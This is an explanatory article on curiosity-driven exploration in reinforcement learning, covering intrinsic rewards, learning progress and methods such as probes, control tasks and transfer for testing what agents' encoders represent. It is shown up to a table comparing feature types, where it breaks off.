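# Curiosity-driven exploration and what reinforcement learning agents learn to represent

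## What do curiosity, encodings and learning progress mean in reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it a high reward, a number it receives after each action. Curiosity-driven exploration is a set of methods in which the agent computes some or all of this reward itself, typically from the errors in its predictions, so it keeps exploring even where nobody has set it a task. By choosing its actions, the agent in effect chooses what it will see next, and those observations train the neural network it uses to interpret them. Researchers therefore study what curious agents learn to represent as well as how widely they explore.

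One example of a reinforcement learning agent is a small wheeled robot with a camera, shut in a room with a ball, a heavy cabinet and a window onto a street. It has no task. At each time step it receives an observation (the camera image) and picks an action, such as a speed for each wheel. It then receives the next image and a reward. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps observations to actions. Learning adjusts the policy to raise the return, a sum of future rewards in which later ones count for less: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, with γ a little below 1.

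A camera image consists of many thousands of numbers, few of which matter. An encoder is the part of the network that turns the image into a shorter vector, the encoding, whose components are called features. One feature might rise as a ball comes closer, but more often the ball's position is spread over many features. These meanings emerge during training without anyone assigning them, and finding them afterwards takes tools such as probes, which are small models that try to predict a labelled property from the encoding. Some agents also have a world model, a network that predicts what follows from the agent's actions. Its main part is usually a forward model, which predicts the next observation or encoding from the current one and the action. An inverse model infers which action led from one observation to the next.

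### Why a rare reward teaches an encoder little

Extrinsic reward is reward set by the task, such as a point whenever the ball reaches the far corner. The encoder can learn a good deal about which features to represent from frequent points but almost nothing from very rare ones, for a reason visible in the training loss.

*URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for agents that first explore without a task, uses a standard design in which a second network, the critic, estimates the return from an action. The critic learns by reducing the squared difference between its current estimate and the sum of the reward just received and its discounted estimate one step later. Suppose the robot, driving at random, never gets the ball into the corner. Every reward is then zero, so a critic that outputs zero for every image reduces the difference to zero, and nothing in the loss trains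 the encoder to distinguish the ball from the cabinet.

How much pre-training helps depends on how much the encoder has to learn. Laskin and colleagues ran the same exploration methods on simulated walkers and a robot arm, once with exact body coordinates as input and once with images. Most methods performed 20 to 50% worse with images. An agent that started from random weights kept up with most of the pre-trained agents when given coordinates but fell behind when given images. The researchers read this as a sign that learning to interpret images is an important part of what pre-training provides. That seems right, though the comparison does not show what the better encoders had learned.

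### Three families of intrinsic reward

Intrinsic reward is reward that the agent computes for itself. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) requires that this computation use only what the agent observes in its lifetime, and no hidden properties of the environment. A bonus computed from the simulator's internal map would not qualify. The learning algorithm can stay the same, since it simply maximises the reward it is given. When the agent also has a task, the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a weighted sum as one common way to combine intrinsic reward with the task's extrinsic reward.

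An agent can also be trained without the extrinsic reward. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) did this in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games, and used the game score only for evaluation. With one kind of encoder, the curious agents outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games. In Breakout, for instance, each brick the ball removes leaves a more complicated pattern that is harder to predict, so the agent earns points while seeking what it can't predict. In some games, including Atlantis, the curious agent scored lower than the random agent. Curiosity and score agree partly because designers built the games to lead a player from one new thing to the next.

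Intrinsic rewards fall into roughly three families, which *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes by the quantity each uses to value experience.

**Curiosity** rewards an agent for prediction error, uncertainty or improvement in its own model. For example, a robot nudges a ball, and its forward model predicts that the ball will roll straight. If the ball glances off a cabinet instead, the size of the prediction error becomes the reward. The term does not imply that the robot feels anything.

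**State novelty**, or entropy, rewards are based on the distribution of states the agent has visited. The simplest version counts visits to each state and gives a smaller reward as the count grows. Two camera images are hardly ever identical, so versions for images usually measure how far a new encoding is from its nearest neighbours among earlier ones. A robot gets a novelty reward for entering a bare corner it has seldom visited, even if its forward model could have predicted the view perfectly and the curiosity reward would therefore be zero.

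**Competence** rewards look to control, that is, to the link between what the agent chooses and what then happens. Skill-discovery methods hand the policy a random label and reward it when a classifier can guess the label from the resulting behaviour, so that label 1 may become "circle the cabinet" and label 2 "push the ball". Empowerment, the other main example, measures how much influence the agent's actions have on its next state. Belikov defines it as the largest mutual information I(A; S′ | s) that any choice of action probabilities can achieve in state s, where mutual information is the number of bits that the action A reveals about the next state S′. One can write it as a difference:

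I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

The entropy H(S′ | s) is high when many different next states can follow. The second term is the uncertainty about the next state that remains once the action is known. On a grid where up, down, left and right lead from the central cell to four different cells, the second term is zero and empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls and leave the agent in place, so there are only three possible outcomes and empowerment drops to about 1.6 bits. The robot's actions do not affect the cars passing the window, so the cars add the same amount to both terms and their contributions cancel. Belikov points out that an agent can have high empowerment while staying in a small area, as long as it has many states there to switch between.

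(Competence also has an everyday meaning, how well a policy does what is asked of it, and a researcher can measure that in any agent, whatever reward trained it.)

Researchers draw the borders between the families differently. Laskin and colleagues use nearly the same three but call them knowledge-based, data-based and competence-based. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) has only two, and counts bonuses for novel states as "artificial curiosity". *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists earlier surveys with further schemes, including one that separates prediction error, novelty and information gain and has no category for skills. Keller and colleagues call their own division an organisational device, since some algorithms mix mechanisms from several families. A result about "curiosity" in one paper may therefore cover methods that another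 paper classifies differently. The narrow sense of the term is more useful for studying what an encoder learns, because a prediction error comes from a model with trainable weights, which may share an encoder with the rest of the agent, whereas simply counting visits does not train anything.

### From prediction error to learning progress

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber developed the first formal version of the idea. *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (Schmidhuber, 1991) proposed rewarding the controller whenever its world model's prediction failed to match reality. As the model learns from its errors, they shrink, the reward fades (the "boredom" of the title), and the controller moves on to something the model cannot yet predict.

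Schmidhuber himself described a flaw in this rule the same year. Some events stay unpredictable however long an agent watches them. The robot at the window cannot learn to predict the colour of the next car, so its error and reward stay high and it keeps watching. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) therefore rewarded the change in the model's reliability instead of its error. The test world had 100 states and reacted to the agent partly at random and partly by fixed rules. The model's error on the rule-governed reactions fell up to ten times faster than under random search, because the agent came to concentrate on the states where the model could still improve.

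Learning progress is the rate at which prediction error or task performance improves. In its simplest form, it is the average error a short while ago minus the average error now. The robot makes no progress on the walls, which it already predicts well, or on the cars. It makes progress on the ball until it predicts the ball well too.

Using that difference without separating activities can reward the robot for merely switching between them. When the robot turns from the street to the cabinet, its error drops at once, so it receives a large reward although it has learned nothing. It could keep collecting rewards by switching back and forth. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, addressed this by dividing the robot's experience into regions and measuring progress within each one. Their system splits a region in two once it holds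 enough examples, and gives each region its own predictor and record of errors. Progress is the fall in a region's smoothed error. At each step the robot usually takes the action whose region has recently shown the most progress, but it sometimes acts at random so that it can revisit neglected regions.

The first test used a simulated robot in a room with a single toy. The robot set its two wheel speeds and the pitch of a sound, and had to predict its distance from the toy. Sounds in one range made the toy jump to the robot, so the distance was always about zero. Sounds in another range stopped the toy, and the distance then depended on the wheel speeds, which took some learning to predict. Sounds in a third range made the toy move at random. After about 250 steps of trying everything, the robot concentrated on the easy sounds, then later shifted to the ones that stopped the toy. It rarely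 chose the random ones. Over 100 repetitions, it learned to predict the distance for sounds that stopped the toy about 2.6 times faster than a robot that acted at random. The random robot was ahead for roughly the first 3,000 steps, because the curious robot was still concentrating on the easy sounds.

In a second experiment, Oudeyer and colleagues put a Sony AIBO robot dog on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could bash. In a typical run, the robot first looked around, then bit and bashed at nothing in particular, and only later aimed each action at the right toy. The researchers also built a simulation from the real robot's data and ran it 200 times. Every run reached a period of reliable biting and 78% reached one of reliable bashing, but only 34% went through the whole sequence in that order, so the stages are a fairly loose tendency.

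These robots had no encoder to train. The simulated one sensed a single distance. The AIBO sensed three yes-or-no values (an object in view, something in the mouth, something swinging in front of it), and its designers had stuck visual tags on the toys to make them easy to detect. The robots learned how their actions affected features that people had already chosen. An agent that receives raw camera images has to learn the features too. In *Artificial Curiosity with Planning for Autonomous Perceptual and Cognitive Development*, Luciw, Graziano and colleagues argue that an agent learning from images must first learn to simplify them, that this learning needs suitable samples, and that an intrinsic reward can steer the agent to the samples that improve its model most.

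### Progress as a reward and progress as a measurement

Learning progress has two uses that are easily confused. It can be a reward that the agent computes and tries to maximise. It can also be a measurement that a researcher makes by plotting how the error or success rate changes over training. This measurement works just as well for an agent that trains on game points and has no curiosity reward.

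Both early studies used learning progress as a reward and measured it separately for evaluation. Schmidhuber's agent was rewarded for the change in its own estimated reliability, while the experimenters scored the model only on the reactions that followed a rule, which they could identify and the agent could not. Oudeyer and colleagues paused learning every 100 actions to test the robot's predictions on examples from a separate run with random actions. Separate measurements are needed because the agent's own estimate of progress depends on where it has chosen to go. Zero progress is also ambiguous, because the robot shows none on the wall, where it has nothing left to learn, and none on the cars, where it never learned anything.

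*Intrinsic motivation, curiosity, and learning* (Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes, 2016) distinguishes progress in predicting the world from progress in competence, meaning how well the agent reaches a goal. The survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a case where the two lead to different rewards. A knowledge-based reward is often low for a state the agent has already visited, but a competence-based reward still encourages the agent to return if it is getting faster at reaching that state.

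### Three routes from curiosity to an encoding

Curiosity can change what an encoder learns in three ways.

On the *loss route*, the curiosity model's own training loss adjusts the encoder. A common choice is an inverse model that must infer the action from the encodings of two successive images. The encoder then has to keep whatever the robot's actions change, such as the ball's position, but can drop the cars. Burda and colleagues note that such features may leave out important things the agent cannot immediately affect. Schmidhuber's first curious system already used the loss route, since the gradient that trained its error predictor also altered the internal representations of the whole network. Curiosity does not require this route, however. Burda and colleagues also computed it in the features of a random encoder that they never trained.

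In the *data route*, curiosity changes the images the encoder learns from but not the encoder's loss. The encoder might, for instance, learn by compressing and reconstructing each image, which requires no reward. But a robot that stays at the window collects images of the street, while one that chases the ball collects images of the ball from every side, so the same encoder with the same loss will learn different representations. Keller and colleagues isolate this route in their comparison of 24 intrinsic rewards. They block gradients from the reward module to the world model, so each reward can shape the model only "through the experience it collects".

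On the *policy route*, intrinsic reward trains the encoder that the policy uses. In the benchmark of Laskin and colleagues, an agent updates its policy, critic and encoder on intrinsic reward for up to two million steps, then has 100,000 steps to adapt all three to a task. The encoder learned nothing from the same loss when every reward was zero, but intrinsic reward is seldom zero. The critic must now predict future intrinsic reward, which favours features that distinguish views likely to lead to more of it from views likely to lead to less. The critic's target keeps changing, though, because views that promise intrinsic reward early in training become predictable later.

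An agent may use all three routes at once, and the policy route usually involves the data route too, because changing the policy changes what the camera sees. To separate the routes, an experimenter has to block gradients, freeze the encoder or train different encoders on the same stored images. Experiments on curious agents isolate different routes, and a result for one route may not hold for another. For example, even if curious agents gather better images for training a separate encoder, a curiosity loss might not have taught that encoder anything.

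## How can one tell what an agent's encoding contains?

To find out what the robot's encoder has learned through curiosity, a researcher can train a probe to detect the ball from the encodings, reuse the encoder on a new task, reconstruct the image, measure distances between encodings or test how the agent behaves. These methods measure different things, so an encoder can do well on one and badly on another.

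### Why a probe needs an untrained encoder for comparison

To probe for the concept "the ball is in view", a researcher freezes the encoder's weights, collects camera images, labels each one yes or no, and computes their encodings. A linear probe multiplies each feature of an encoding by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs yes if the sum passes a threshold. Training on some of the images sets the probe's weights and threshold, and its score is its accuracy on the rest. Researchers keep the probe simple because a large network could learn to find the ball even from barely processed pixels, so its success would reveal little about the encoder.

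Suppose there are 1,000 test images, half of them with the ball in view, and the probe gets 900 right. That is 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The researcher then trains the same kind of probe on an untrained encoder, which has the same architecture but still has its random starting weights, and this probe gets 850 right. So 35 of the 40 points above guessing were available before the encoder had learned anything, and a claim that the agent *learned* to represent the ball rests on the other 5. Those 5 points are probably not due to chance, since they come to more than three standard errors if the images are independent (successive frames of a video are not).

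Untrained encoders do well on linear probes because random weights mix the information in an image without erasing it. With hundreds of these mixed features available, some weighted sum of them will often track the ball. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a linear probe can read broad families of functions of the input from a randomly initialised network.

The effect is large in practice. In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) took labels for 22 games from the console's memory, which holds values such as the positions of characters and balls, the score and the room number. Their F1 scores run from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed cases and false alarms. Always answering with the most common value scored 0.14 on average, an untrained encoder 0.44, and an encoder trained directly on the labels 0.82. An autoencoder,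 which learns by compressing and reconstructing each frame, scored only 0.40.

Anand and colleagues also probed agents that had trained on the game score for 50 million frames. The agents' encoders averaged 0.27, while an untrained encoder scored 0.38 on the same frames. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are so rare that the agent never scored a point, the trained encoder scored 0.07 and the untrained one 0.68. The researchers call these results preliminary, but the results fit the earlier argument that an encoder learns little from a rare reward, and suggest that training on such a reward can even make the encoding harder to read.

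The Pong result is a reason to interpret low probe scores cautiously. The agent won every point, yet the probe scored 0.09 on its encoder and 0.10 on the untrained one. The agent could hardly have played that well without responding to the ball. Its policy was a single linear layer on top of the encoding, so the encoding had to make the right move easy to read, but not the exact coordinates that the probe tested for.

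### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can also score highly because it has enough capacity to memorise the answers. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this while studying ELMo, an early language model. In the real task, the probe labelled each word with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang assigned each word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

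Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes are almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the second can memorise far more. Selectivity can also reverse a ranking based on accuracy. The first layer of ELMo gave slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

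Camera images do not recur as words do, so experimenters have to scramble something else when they study agents. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, scrambled the cells of the board for an agent that plays the game Hex. *Refit the Probe* (2026) instead shuffled the labels between whole sequences in three synthetic tasks. The control probes stayed at chance, while nearly all the real ones came close to 100% accuracy.

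A control that stays at guessing level rules out leaks between the training and test data, but it doesn't show what the encoder learned. In the ball example, shuffled labels would give 50%, so selectivity would be 40 for the trained encoder and 35 for the untrained one. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity to mean that the representation genuinely encodes the property. That may be true of both encoders here, but high selectivity doesn't establish that training put the property there. Hewitt and Liang present selectivity as a complement to comparisons with random representations, so a careful study should report both.

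Selectivity also has a weakness. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting a language model, which reached 74.5% on a control task with random tags. Selectivity would have ranked it the worst of the probes compared, but the paper's other experiments pointed the opposite way. The paper questions the assumption that success on random tags must come from the probe alone. An encoding that identifies each word very clearly makes the random tags easier to look up, so the encoding may account for part of the control score.

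### Does a successful probe show a linear representation?

Researchers often draw a further conclusion from a good linear probe, namely that the concept is one of the main directions along which the encoding varies. In October 2026 Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026), argued that probe accuracy is "neither necessary nor sufficient evidence" for this. They write the encoding of an image x as

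f(x) = Wz + μ + ε

where z lists the concepts (scaled to equal variance and uncorrelated with one another), W is a fixed matrix, μ is a constant and ε is whatever remains, uncorrelated with z. If ε is small compared with Wz, they call the encoder a "linear world model" of those concepts. The phrase is unfortunate here, since it has nothing to do with predicting what follows from an action.

A good probe is not sufficient because it does not measure ε, which may be large. If an encoding has 100 uncorrelated features of equal variance and two of them are the ball's coordinates, a probe recovers the coordinates perfectly, but they account for only 2% of the variation in the encoding. Kutluozen and colleagues also show mathematically that almost any smooth quantity can be read out linearly from a wide enough set of random features. In their simulation, with two concepts and an untrained network,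 the probe's R² (the share of variance it predicts) came close to 1 at a width of about 100 features.

They propose three further tests:

- *Reverse predictivity* runs the regression backwards, predicting the features from the concepts. In the example above it gives 0.02. A small set of concepts can never explain more variance than the same number of the encoding's strongest directions contain, so the researchers also report the result as a share of that ceiling.
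- *Spectral concentration* asks how far the strongest directions are themselves linear functions of the concepts.
- *Transfer* means training the probe on images in one visual style and testing it in another.

The main experiment used drawn scenes of people and animals in two styles, one underwater and one in the American West, with 12 position coordinates as the concepts. The encoder was DINOv3, a large image model that learned from unlabelled pictures. Kutluozen and colleagues compared it with an untrained copy:

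| Measure | Trained DINOv3 | Untrained copy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe, R² | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Reverse predictivity, R² | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Reverse predictivity, share of ceiling | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Correlation after change of style | 0.46 | 0.10 |

Training clearly did more than the ordinary probe suggests, yet the positions account for less than a third of the variance they could. The score of the baseline, the untrained copy, depended heavily on the penalty on large probe weights. Tuning this penalty instead of keeping it fixed raised the untrained copy's score from 0.33 to 0.66, but the trained encoder's only from 0.88 to 0.91. An experimenter who does not tune the probe for each encoder can therefore make training look much more effective than it was.

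The new tests do not rank encoders by quality either. On dSprites, images of one simple shape on a plain background, the trained DINOv3 scored higher than its untrained copy with the ordinary probe (0.42 against 0.16) but lower on reverse predictivity (0.09 against 0.61). The shape's position and size account for much of the variation in these images' pixels, so an encoder that stays close to its input scores well without learning anything. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore treat a low score as evidence against a linear world model, but not a high score as proof of one.

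They also claim that a linear probe can fail on a representation that *is* linear. This happens under superposition, when an encoding holds more concepts than it has features. Suppose an encoding has two features, the cabinet adds (1, 0), the window adds (0, 1), the ball adds (0.4, 0.4), and at most one of them is ever in view. The encoding is linear because it is a sum of concept vectors, and each view has its own point. But the ball's point lies inside the triangle formed by the cabinet, the window and the empty view at (0, 0), so no straight line can separate it from all three. A linear probe therefore can't detect the ball, although a slightly more flexible probe could.

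In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) estimate that recovering a million concepts, of which 100 are active at a time, requires an encoding of about 920 dimensions with a nonlinear method and about 20,000 with a linear one.

Kutluozen and colleagues did not test any encoders from reinforcement learning agents. A probe that clearly beats its baselines is still good evidence that the ball's position is available to a policy. The critique matters more when someone claims that curiosity has *organised* an encoding around objects, or expects the same probe to work in a new room.

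### Reusing the encoder on a new task

Frozen transfer doesn't require the researcher to choose concepts in advance. The researcher fixes the encoder, trains a new policy on top of it for some task, such as pushing the ball into a corner, and measures the return. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, say that the most common way to judge a learned encoding is by the return an agent achieves with it. A high return shows that the encoding holds enough information for the task, in a form the new policy can use.

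A low return is harder to interpret, because the ball may be missing from the encoding or the new policy may never have reached the corner while exploring. Echchahed and Castro point out that results vary a good deal between runs and depend on the learning algorithm, so the method takes many repetitions and a lot of computing. The return also does not show which features the policy used. For example, a robot might find the corner by the light from the window.

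The encoder must also stay frozen. In the benchmark by Laskin and colleagues, the agents kept adapting their encoders to the task, so a good result there might reflect how useful the encoder was as a starting point for further learning more than what its encoding already contained.

### Reconstructions and distances

A researcher can also train a decoder to redraw the camera image from the frozen encoding, which requires no labels. If the redrawn ball follows the real one around the room, the encoding must contain its position. If the ball is missing, the encoding may still contain its position, because a decoder trained to minimise the average pixel error can leave out a small object with little increase in error. A ball 3 pixels wide and 3 high covers only about 0.2% of a 64 by 64 pixel image. Anand and colleagues give the same explanation for why encoders trained by reconstruction capture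 small objects poorly. On those objects, their autoencoder scored 0.18, whereas a method that compared small patches of successive frames scored 0.51.

Reconstructions can also make an encoding seem to contain more than it does. If a cabinet stands in the same place in every training image, the decoder can learn to draw it there whatever the encoding contains. A fair test would move the cabinet and check whether it also moves in the reconstruction.

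Geometric measures are based on which images the encoder places close together. One, described by Echchahed and Castro, finds each image's nearest neighbours among the encodings and averages the squared difference in their true states. If the three nearest neighbours of an image show the ball 10, 20 and 30 cm from its position in that image, the error is (100 + 400 + 900) / 3, or about 467 cm². A small error means that nearby encodings correspond to nearby ball positions, which makes it easier for a policy to generalise from one to the other. But the features that vary most have the largest effect on the distances. If passing cars cause most of the variation, two images with the ball in quite different places can be close neighbours, even though a probe can easily recover the ball's position from the encodings.

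Other geometric measures can be computed without the true states. Effective rank, for example, is roughly the number of independent directions in which the encodings vary. It can reveal an encoder that gives almost the same output for every input, but a high rank may come from encoding the ball or from encoding flickering light.

### Testing what the agent does

All these methods can find information that the policy never uses. Researchers can test the agent's behaviour instead. If a robot's task is to reach the ball, they might put the ball on the left in half the trials and on the right in the others, keep everything else the same, and check whether the robot turns towards the ball. Lovering and colleagues built their tests from Hex positions that the agent can win only by playing the moves a concept calls for.

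Passing the test shows that something correlated with the ball's position affects the policy, though this could be the ball's shadow. Failing it does not show that the encoding lacks information about the ball. This matters particularly for curious agents, because a robot that already predicts the ball well gets no curiosity reward for approaching it and may drive past.

An experimenter can test whether an encoding affects behaviour by changing the encoding and seeing whether the agent's actions change. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* with an agent trained on task rewards to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They first used linear probes to find what looked like plans in the network's internal state, then altered those plans and could steer the agent into carrying out different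 ones. This is stronger evidence than a probe or a behavioural test alone, because it links a particular part of the internal state to what the agent does.

### Concepts that change with the policy

The Sokoban study also illustrates a difficulty that hardly arises with ordinary image models. One of its concepts labels each square with the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, or "never" if it will not do so again. The board alone doesn't determine these labels, because a different policy would have given the same board different ones. Bush and colleagues therefore had to let the agent finish the episode and then label the squares from what it did.

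To track a concept that depends on the agent's behaviour, such as a plan, researchers must run the agent at each training checkpoint, label its behaviour again and train a new probe. A probe fitted to the final agent would test for plans that the earlier agent never had. Concepts that depend only on the situation, such as "the ball is in view", keep their labels but still need a new probe at each checkpoint, because training can change which features encode a concept. The old probe then fails even though the information is still there.

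Scores from different checkpoints are not fully comparable, even when a new probe is trained for each one. Early in training the agent acts almost at random, so no encoding could contain its next push, which depends on choices it has not yet made. As the policy becomes more consistent, the agent's future actions become easier to predict from the board, and the probe's score can rise without any improvement in the encoder. Bush and colleagues compared probes on their final agent's encoding with probes that received the raw board, and the raw-board probes did far worse. Repeating that comparison at every checkpoint would show how much of a rise in score comes from labels becoming easier to predict.

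The mix of labels also changes. If 95% of squares are labelled "never", a probe that always predicts "never" is 95% accurate. Bush and colleagues instead used macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of the five labels so that rare ones count equally. That probe's macro F1 would be only about 0.19.

### Images that the agent chose itself

A second difficulty is that agents collect different images, and some sets of images are more varied or harder to read than others. If each agent is probed on its own images, these differences can affect its score. Anand and colleagues probed untrained encoders on frames from a randomly acting agent and on frames from an agent trained on the game score. The average probe score was 0.44 on the random agent's frames and 0.38 on the trained agent's. In Breakout it fell from 0.51 to 0.34, while in Boxing it rose from 0.19 to 0.30. Differences of this size could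 easily be mistaken for an effect of curiosity on the encoder.

*Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Pandev, 2025) has this problem in an extreme form. Pandev trained five agents for a million steps each on CoinRun, a platform game with generated levels. Three received a curiosity reward, and two learned only from the game's reward. To compare the agents' internal representations, Pandev collected frames from each agent and trained a separate autoencoder, with a 32-number encoding, on each set. The autoencoder for one of the curious agents gave sharp reconstructions and well-separated clusters, with a silhouette score (a measure of separation that is at most 1) of 0.46. The one for DQN, an agent without curiosity, gave blurred reconstructions and a score of 0.28. Pandev concluded that curiosity had given the agents richer and more structured representations.

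Pandev measured how well a new network could compress the frames each agent had gathered. That comparison did not use the agents' own encoders, so replacing them with random numbers after the frames were saved would not have changed the reconstructions or the clusters. The results may be useful evidence about the data route, since a curious agent that reaches more of the game could supply better training images. But even there the clusters are ambiguous. Frames from several levels may fall into neat groups simply because the levels have different backgrounds. Pandev attributed DQN's good result on another clustering measure to narrow, overfitted representations, but a narrow range of frames would explain it equally well.

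Comparing encoders fairly requires running the same images through each agent's frozen encoder, and preferably testing every encoder on every agent's images. Suppose a probe scores 80% on a curious agent's encoder and 66% on a task-trained agent's encoder when each is tested on its own agent's images. When the experimenter swaps the images, the curious agent's encoder scores 70% and the task-trained agent's scores 76%. The encoders therefore differ by only 4 points on either set of images, and the other 10 points of the original 14-point gap come from the images.

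## How does a curiosity objective decide which features are learned?

A training loss adjusts the encoder inside the curiosity model; the curiosity reward does not do this by itself. If two methods have nearly the same reward but quite different losses, their encoders learn different features.

### The Intrinsic Curiosity Module

The simplest curious agent would predict the next camera image pixel by pixel and take the prediction error as its reward. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, point out that leaves moving in a breeze would keep such an agent watching. An image can change because of things the agent controls, things it doesn't control but that can affect it (such as a car with another driver), or things it neither controls nor is affected by (such as the leaves). Pathak and colleagues want an encoding that captures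 the first two and leaves out the third.

Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module learns this encoding from the agent's own actions. For two successive images sₜ and sₜ₊₁ and the action aₜ between them, it works as follows:

1. An encoder φ turns the images into the encodings φ(sₜ) and φ(sₜ₊₁).
2. An inverse model receives both encodings and gives a probability to each possible action. Its loss L_I is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the action the agent really took.
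3. A forward model receives φ(sₜ) and aₜ and outputs φ̂(sₜ₊₁), its prediction of the next encoding. Its loss is L_F = ½‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖².
4. The curiosity reward is the forward model's error times a constant, rₜ = ηL_F.

Training minimises (1 − β)L_I + βL_F with β = 0.2, so the inverse loss L_I has four times the weight of the forward loss L_F. Both losses can adjust the encoder. The forward loss would be useless on its own, because an encoder that gave every image the same vector would make the next encoding perfectly predictable and the reward zero. The inverse loss rules this out, because identical encodings contain no information about the action taken between them.

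Pathak and colleagues gave the policy a separate network with its own image-processing layers, which learned from the reward. The policy does not use the curiosity module's features, which affect it only by determining which events produce a large prediction error.

### What the inverse loss keeps and what it loses

Bayes' rule shows what an ideal inverse model needs. Let x be everything in the room that the robot's actions change or that alters their effect, and let e be the traffic outside, so that a state is s = (x, e). If the traffic develops by itself, the probability that action a led from s to s′ is

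p(a | s, s′) = π(a | s) p(x′ | x, a) / Σ_b π(b | s) p(x′ | x, b)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses a. The probability of the new traffic, p(e′ | e), is the same for every action, so it cancels out of the fraction. If the policy also ignores the traffic, e disappears from the formula altogether, and an encoder that drops the cars can reach just as low an inverse loss as one that keeps them. With four equally likely actions, for instance, guessing costs 2 bits per action. An encoding that shows how the robot has moved can bring this down to zero, and adding the cars cannot improve on zero.

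The inverse loss does not penalise an encoder for keeping the cars either, but the forward loss does, because the cars are hard to predict. This puts some pressure on the encoder to drop them during training.

The encoder can drop useful features in the same way, since it has to keep only enough to identify the action. When the robot drives forward, the walls grow in its view, which is enough to identify the action, so the encoder may drop even the ball the robot is pushing. A key that the agent picked up a minute ago does not help to identify its latest action, although the key will later open a door. Another robot on a collision course does not help either, although Pathak and colleagues wanted the encoding to include things that can affect the agent.

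The cars do not drop out if the policy reacts to them, because the formula still contains π(a | s) and the traffic then helps to identify the action. A robot that turned left whenever a red car passed would in effect train its encoder to detect red cars.

*Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach, 2026) demonstrates this with AC-State, whose inverse model infers the first action taken between one observation and a later one. The data came from a two-dimensional maze with one extra noise variable, where a hand-written policy mixed steps towards a goal with pushes that depended on the noise. When the policy was 95% independent of the noise, the encoder largely ignored it. The encoder captured more of the noise at 60% independence, and more still at 20%. An inverse loss therefore filters out a distraction only to the extent that the policy collecting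 the data acts independently of it.

Pathak and colleagues tested their module in VizDoom, a 3D video game, on a map of nine rooms where the only extrinsic reward was +1 for finding a vest. Starting 270 steps from the vest, an agent without curiosity never learned the task, but agents made curious by either the module or pixel prediction did. From 350 steps away, only the agent with the module learned it, in 66% of its runs (two of three). The researchers then returned to the 270-step start and replaced 40% of every image with white noise. The agent with the module still reached a perfect score, while the pixel-predicting agent struggled.

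These results concern exploration. In the noise test, the noise did not dominate the reward, as the derivation predicts for something the agent cannot influence. The test does not show which useful features the encoder kept, and identifying them would require a probe.

### Random network distillation

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) computes a curiosity reward without a trained encoder. Two networks both receive the agent's current image x. The target network f has fixed random weights. The predictor f̂ learns to reproduce the target's output on the images the agent has collected, and the reward is the remaining error, ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖². The error is small for images like those the predictor has often trained on and larger for unfamiliar ones.

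The researchers tested this by training predictors on sets of handwritten digits, each mixing zeros with a different number of images of another digit. Predictors trained on more examples of the other digit had lower error on new images of it.

No loss trains the target encoder. The distillation loss trains the predictor, but nothing else uses the predictor's features. The policy has its own network, which learns from the reward. The target's random features still influence where the agent goes, though. If they hardly respond to a small ball, a ball in a new place will produce hardly any prediction error, even if investigating it would be useful to the robot. The target also cannot adapt to the scale of its inputs, so Burda and colleagues had to normalise the images. Otherwise, the target's output might have barely varied from one image to the next.

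Random network distillation is usually considered a curiosity method because its reward is a prediction error. In practice, the reward behaves more like a visit count, since the error depends on how familiar an image is, not on how well the agent can predict the effects of its actions.

### Pixels, random features, autoencoders and inverse features

The large-scale study in which curious agents played 48 Atari games without seeing the score also compared four kinds of features. The reward was always the error of a forward model, and only the encoding that the model had to predict was different. Burda and colleagues wanted features that are stable (they do not change during training), compact (low-dimensional and free of irrelevant detail) and sufficient (they contain everything important). They expected no option to have all three qualities:

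| Features | Loss that trains the encoder | Stable | Compact | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | None, there is no encoder | Yes | No | Yes |
| Random | None | Yes | Maybe | Maybe |
| Autoencoder | Compressing and reconstructing the image | No | Yes | Yes |
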